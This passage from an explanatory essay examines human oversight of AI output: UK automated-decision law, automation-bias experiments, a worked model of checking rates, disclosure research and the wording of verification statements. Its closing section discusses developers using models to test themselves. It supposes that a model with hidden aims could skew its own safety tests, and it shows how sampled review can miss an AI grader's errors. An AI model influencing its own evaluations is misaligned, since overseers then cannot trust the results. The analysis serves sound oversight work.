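Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this reasoning depends on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judgment sets no percentage, so it is unclear whether the reasoning would still apply if a lender overrode one low score in five.

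The UK has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The change took effect in February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026) and made the law more permissive. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (Inside Privacy, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*, 2026). The Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that most people would lose their existing right to human involvement in significant decisions, keeping it only where the decision uses specially protected data. Health data is in that category, so hospital patients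 keep more of the old protection than loan applicants do.

Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, human involvement is meaningful only if a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) adds that review should be timely.

The ICO tested this idea on employers who use software to score job applicants. It often found that the software was effectively making the decisions, although most employers believed it only supported them because a manager looked at the scores and chose candidates by hand. In the ICO's case study, the software rates applicants red, amber or green. A manager who has been trained to review everyone reads the green applications carefully but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Those rejections are therefore automated decisions,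 even though the manager makes human decisions about the green applicants.

The manager's example is a reason to doubt what organisations report about their own oversight. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of businesses that had adopted AI said they checked its output, and only 2% reported no oversight. Some of the businesses that said they checked may do so in the same way as the manager.

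Neither law clearly covers the analyst's use of a model, because a cut-off is a rule for all patients, not a decision about one. But if the hospital's software automatically sent home everyone who scored 9 or less, that would probably be an automated decision about each patient, and a patient could ask about the logic. The hospital would then be in the lender's position. It could tell the patient that the cut-off is 9, but it could explain why only if the analyst had recorded where the number came from and how she tested it.

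### How often reviewers catch AI errors

Experts can make many more mistakes when an AI system misleads them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

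Training in AI may not be enough to prevent this. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on AI, diagnosed six written cases. Half of them saw ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw advice without those errors.

Both experiments included many more errors than a good model would make, so the reviewers may have caught a larger share of them than they would in practice. People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. A reviewer who has read 200 correct summaries may no longer be looking for a mistake in the next one.

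*Automation bias* means deferring too readily to a machine. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following bad advice from missing a problem that the machine didn't flag. It also suggests that a model's explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone, and can otherwise increase it. For example, an analyst can easily check a citation, but a persuasive paragraph about why the cut-off should be 9 may only make them more confident in that number.

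Having people decide before they see the AI's answer reduces overreliance. The analyst could calculate a cut-off before asking the model for one. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which participants rated such designs less favourably than easier ones, so a hospital that wants analysts to work this way may have to require it.

Another option is to have AI check AI. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which could take up much of a reviewer's time. The result is still encouraging for the 40 summaries, but less so for the list of options, where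 the most likely fault is an omission.

### When a better model leaves more mistakes

A more accurate model should produce a more accurate report, but it may not if the analyst responds by checking less. Let e be the share of summaries that contain a serious error, c the share that she checks and d the chance that a check finds an error. If she chooses which summaries to check at random, the share that are still wrong afterwards is:

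r = e × (1 − c × d)

Suppose an older model gets 8 of the 40 summaries wrong. She doesn't trust it, so she checks them all, and each check has a 75% chance of finding an error if there is one. On average, she catches 6 errors and misses 2. A newer model gets only 4 wrong. The table shows what happens as she relies more on the newer model. The numbers are invented, and the results are averages.

| Model | Wrong at first | Summaries checked | Errors caught | Errors left |
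|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 8 | 40 | 6 | 2 (5%) |
| Newer | 4 | 40 | 3 | 1 (2.5%) |
| Newer | 4 | 27 | 2 | 2 (5%) |
| Newer | 4 | 10 | 0.75 | 3.25 (8.1%) |
| Newer | 4 | None | 0 | 4 (10%) |

The newer model makes half as many errors, but if she checks only ten summaries, the report ends up with more errors than before. She has to check about 27 to do as well as she did with the older model. Some reduction in checking is reasonable, because with a model that got only one summary in 40 wrong, she could check none and still leave fewer errors than in the first row.

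A reviewer can't judge how much to relax her checks without knowing the model's error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of getting that rate wrong, using an AI model as the reviewer. When the AI reviewer was told that 3% of drafts contained errors, but the true rate was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When it was given the true rate, it looked something up in every review, and no wrong figures reached the client.

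The misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft. But the researchers counted each missed error as a loss of 600 minutes, so it also lost 0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes. The reviewer was a model following time values written into its instructions, so the experiment demonstrates the arithmetic more than it provides evidence about people. A tired analyst with a deadline might well check less than the model did.

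### Objections to relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by creating a false sense of security. A government can adopt a faulty system, assign an official to oversee it and claim that the system is safe.

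The radiologists' results support the first part of Green's argument. The second part fits the ICO's employers, who cited their managers as proof that the software wasn't making decisions. But Green is writing about systems that process many people's cases, where each official has little time and little say in the design. An analyst who spends three months on one report has far more control. Removing a weak human check would also leave patients with no check at all.

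Green proposes that agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable for the job and that the planned oversight works, and that the public then have a say. A hospital could test its oversight on a small scale by planting errors in eight summaries and counting how many the analyst finds. If she finds six, the hospital has a rough value for d in the formula above. Finding only two would show that it shouldn't rely on her signature for summaries like these.

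In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can take the blame for a failure even though they had little control over what happened. They then protect the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Disclosure could make the analyst's position worse in this respect. If she writes that she reviewed all the AI output and a patient comes to harm, the hospital can point to that sentence, even if it gave her two days to check 40 studies.

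The withdrawn rulings partly fit this pattern, since one judge blamed an intern and the other a clerk. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned them, replied that this explained the errors but "ultimately doesn't matter", just as a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming an assistant. That is the right answer to a signatory who blames a subordinate.

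Elish's point about crumple zones applies only when the person blamed couldn't realistically have done better. The intern who chose to use ChatGPT against the rules deserves criticism, and so does an analyst who had a month to check the cut-off but went home early. A fair record of oversight should therefore include how much time the organisation allowed and whether the reviewer could have refused to sign.

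### Can disclosure make people less careful?

People who disclose a problem may feel they have dealt with it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with conflicts of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly. Advisers who could examine the jars closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the participants guessed high.

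On average, advisers with no such conflict suggested about $16, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those who knew their conflict would be disclosed about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate than when they didn't know.

Advisers likely exaggerate for two reasons. They may raise their suggestions because they expect clients to discount them. They may also feel that exaggerating is acceptable once a client has been warned, and a 2011 follow-up by the same researchers supported this second explanation.

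An analyst has no reason to exaggerate the cut-off, but the second reason could still apply to her. Once she has written that a model summarised the studies, she may check fewer of them because she feels that the hospital has accepted the risk, even though the hospital may not realise that it has accepted anything.

Later experiments had more encouraging results. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict of interest. Advisers were more likely to refuse the conflict if they would have to disclose it, because refusing let them report that they had none. Sah found in 2019 that disclosure could also reduce bias when advisers had a strong norm of putting the client first, as in medicine.

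None of these experiments involved AI, so they can only suggest how to write a disclosure. In the coin experiment, advisers disclosed a conflict of interest they couldn't avoid. Disclosing that "AI was used" is similar, because it stays true however carelessly the analyst works. If she also discloses what she checked, she can gain by checking more, much as Sah and Loewenstein's advisers gained by refusing the conflict.

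### What to write about checking

Weaver and colleagues gave examples of three kinds of verification statement in their July 2026 consultation. In the generic kind, the authors state that they reviewed and edited all AI content. In the rigorous example, at least two authors have reviewed everything, verified it against primary sources and "benchmarked where applicable", and all the authors have approved it. The descriptive examples explain who did what. In one, an author removed biased wording from AI-generated survey questions, the team tried the survey out, and another author compared every cited study with the original.

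| Kind of statement | What would show that it was false | Could Deloitte's team have truthfully signed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Almost nothing | Probably, since staff had reviewed the output |
| Rigorous | One source that nobody had looked up | No |
| Descriptive | A check that the named person hadn't done | Only if it described the limited checks they did |

The rigorous statement commits authors to the most, but its wording is standard, so they can copy it without thinking, as with the identical statement in 95 ICLR submissions. "Where applicable" also lets them decide that benchmarking wasn't needed. The hospital's analyst could never sign the statement because she works alone.

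A descriptive statement can be useful even if it admits that the checking was weak. If Deloitte had written that staff had reviewed the format of the citations but not looked up the sources, DEWR would have known to look them up. In answer to the consultation's question, authors should also report what they couldn't check, because readers need to be most careful with that material.

The details need not all go in the article. The consultation raises the possibility of keeping them in a repository or supplying them on request. For the hospital, a paragraph would do. With invented figures, it might read:

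> A language model proposed the cut-off of 9. I tested cut-offs from 6 to 12 on the records of 1,200 of our patients. Cut-offs of 8 and 9 performed almost equally well. I chose 9 because it leads to fewer unnecessary procedures, but 8 would miss fewer people who are ill. The model also summarised the 40 studies. I checked the 12 summaries that bear on the cut-off against the original papers and corrected two. I also checked 10 of the other 28, chosen at random, and corrected one. I did not check the remaining 18. The model listed the options in section 2, and I asked two clinicians whether any were missing. It drafted sections 3 and 4, which I checked against my notes. I kept the full conversations, and the hospital can ask to see them.

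One error in a random sample of ten suggests about two more among the 18 unchecked summaries, though so small a sample gives only a rough estimate. Since none of the 18 affects the cut-off, the hospital's managers may decide not to worry. They can also see that choosing between 8 and 9 depends on how they weigh missed illness against needless procedures. That decision is theirs as much as the analyst's, and without the disclosure they might never have known about it.

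### AI developers and their own safety tests

Companies that build AI models also have to decide what to disclose about their own use of AI. Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests it for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and publishes the results in a document called a system card. The developer's models can write the test software, play the user who tries to provoke bad behaviour, grade the answers and help interpret the results.

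Some AI developers have disclosed using a model to help build or test that same model. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff, under time pressure, had used the new model extensively to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that this could let a model with bad aims influence the tests meant to measure it. The card also describes audits in which Claude models questioned the new model and scored its behaviour. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's training and diagnose its evaluation results.

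Anthropic's disclosure is the more useful of the two because it appears with the safety results and explains why the use matters. An outside overseer, such as a government institute or an independent auditor, would still want to know which tests the model's changes affected and whether anyone reran those tests with software the model hadn't changed.

A model could have a stake in the results of its own safety tests, though it has none in the hospital's cut-off. If it had aims its developer would object to, it would have a reason to make the results look good. Even a model without such aims could share blind spots with the model it is grading, particularly if the two had similar training.

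Human review may not reveal an AI grader's mistakes. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and the new model behaves dangerously in 100 of them. An AI grader flags 60 of these and misses the other 40. People then read the 60, along with 200 conversations chosen at random from the 9,940 that the grader passed. On average, the random sample will contain 200 × 40 / 9,940, or about 0.8, of the missed cases, and there is about a 45% chance that it will contain none. If it contains none, the developer could truthfully write that people had reviewed a sample of the grader's decisions and found no mistakes.

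An overseer who knew only that "humans reviewed the results" could not detect the problem. Knowing the sample size would let her work out how little the sample proved. If she also knew which model did the grading, she could have a different developer's model grade the same conversations. This is worth doing because AI systems differ in what they miss, as Litvak found using planted errors.
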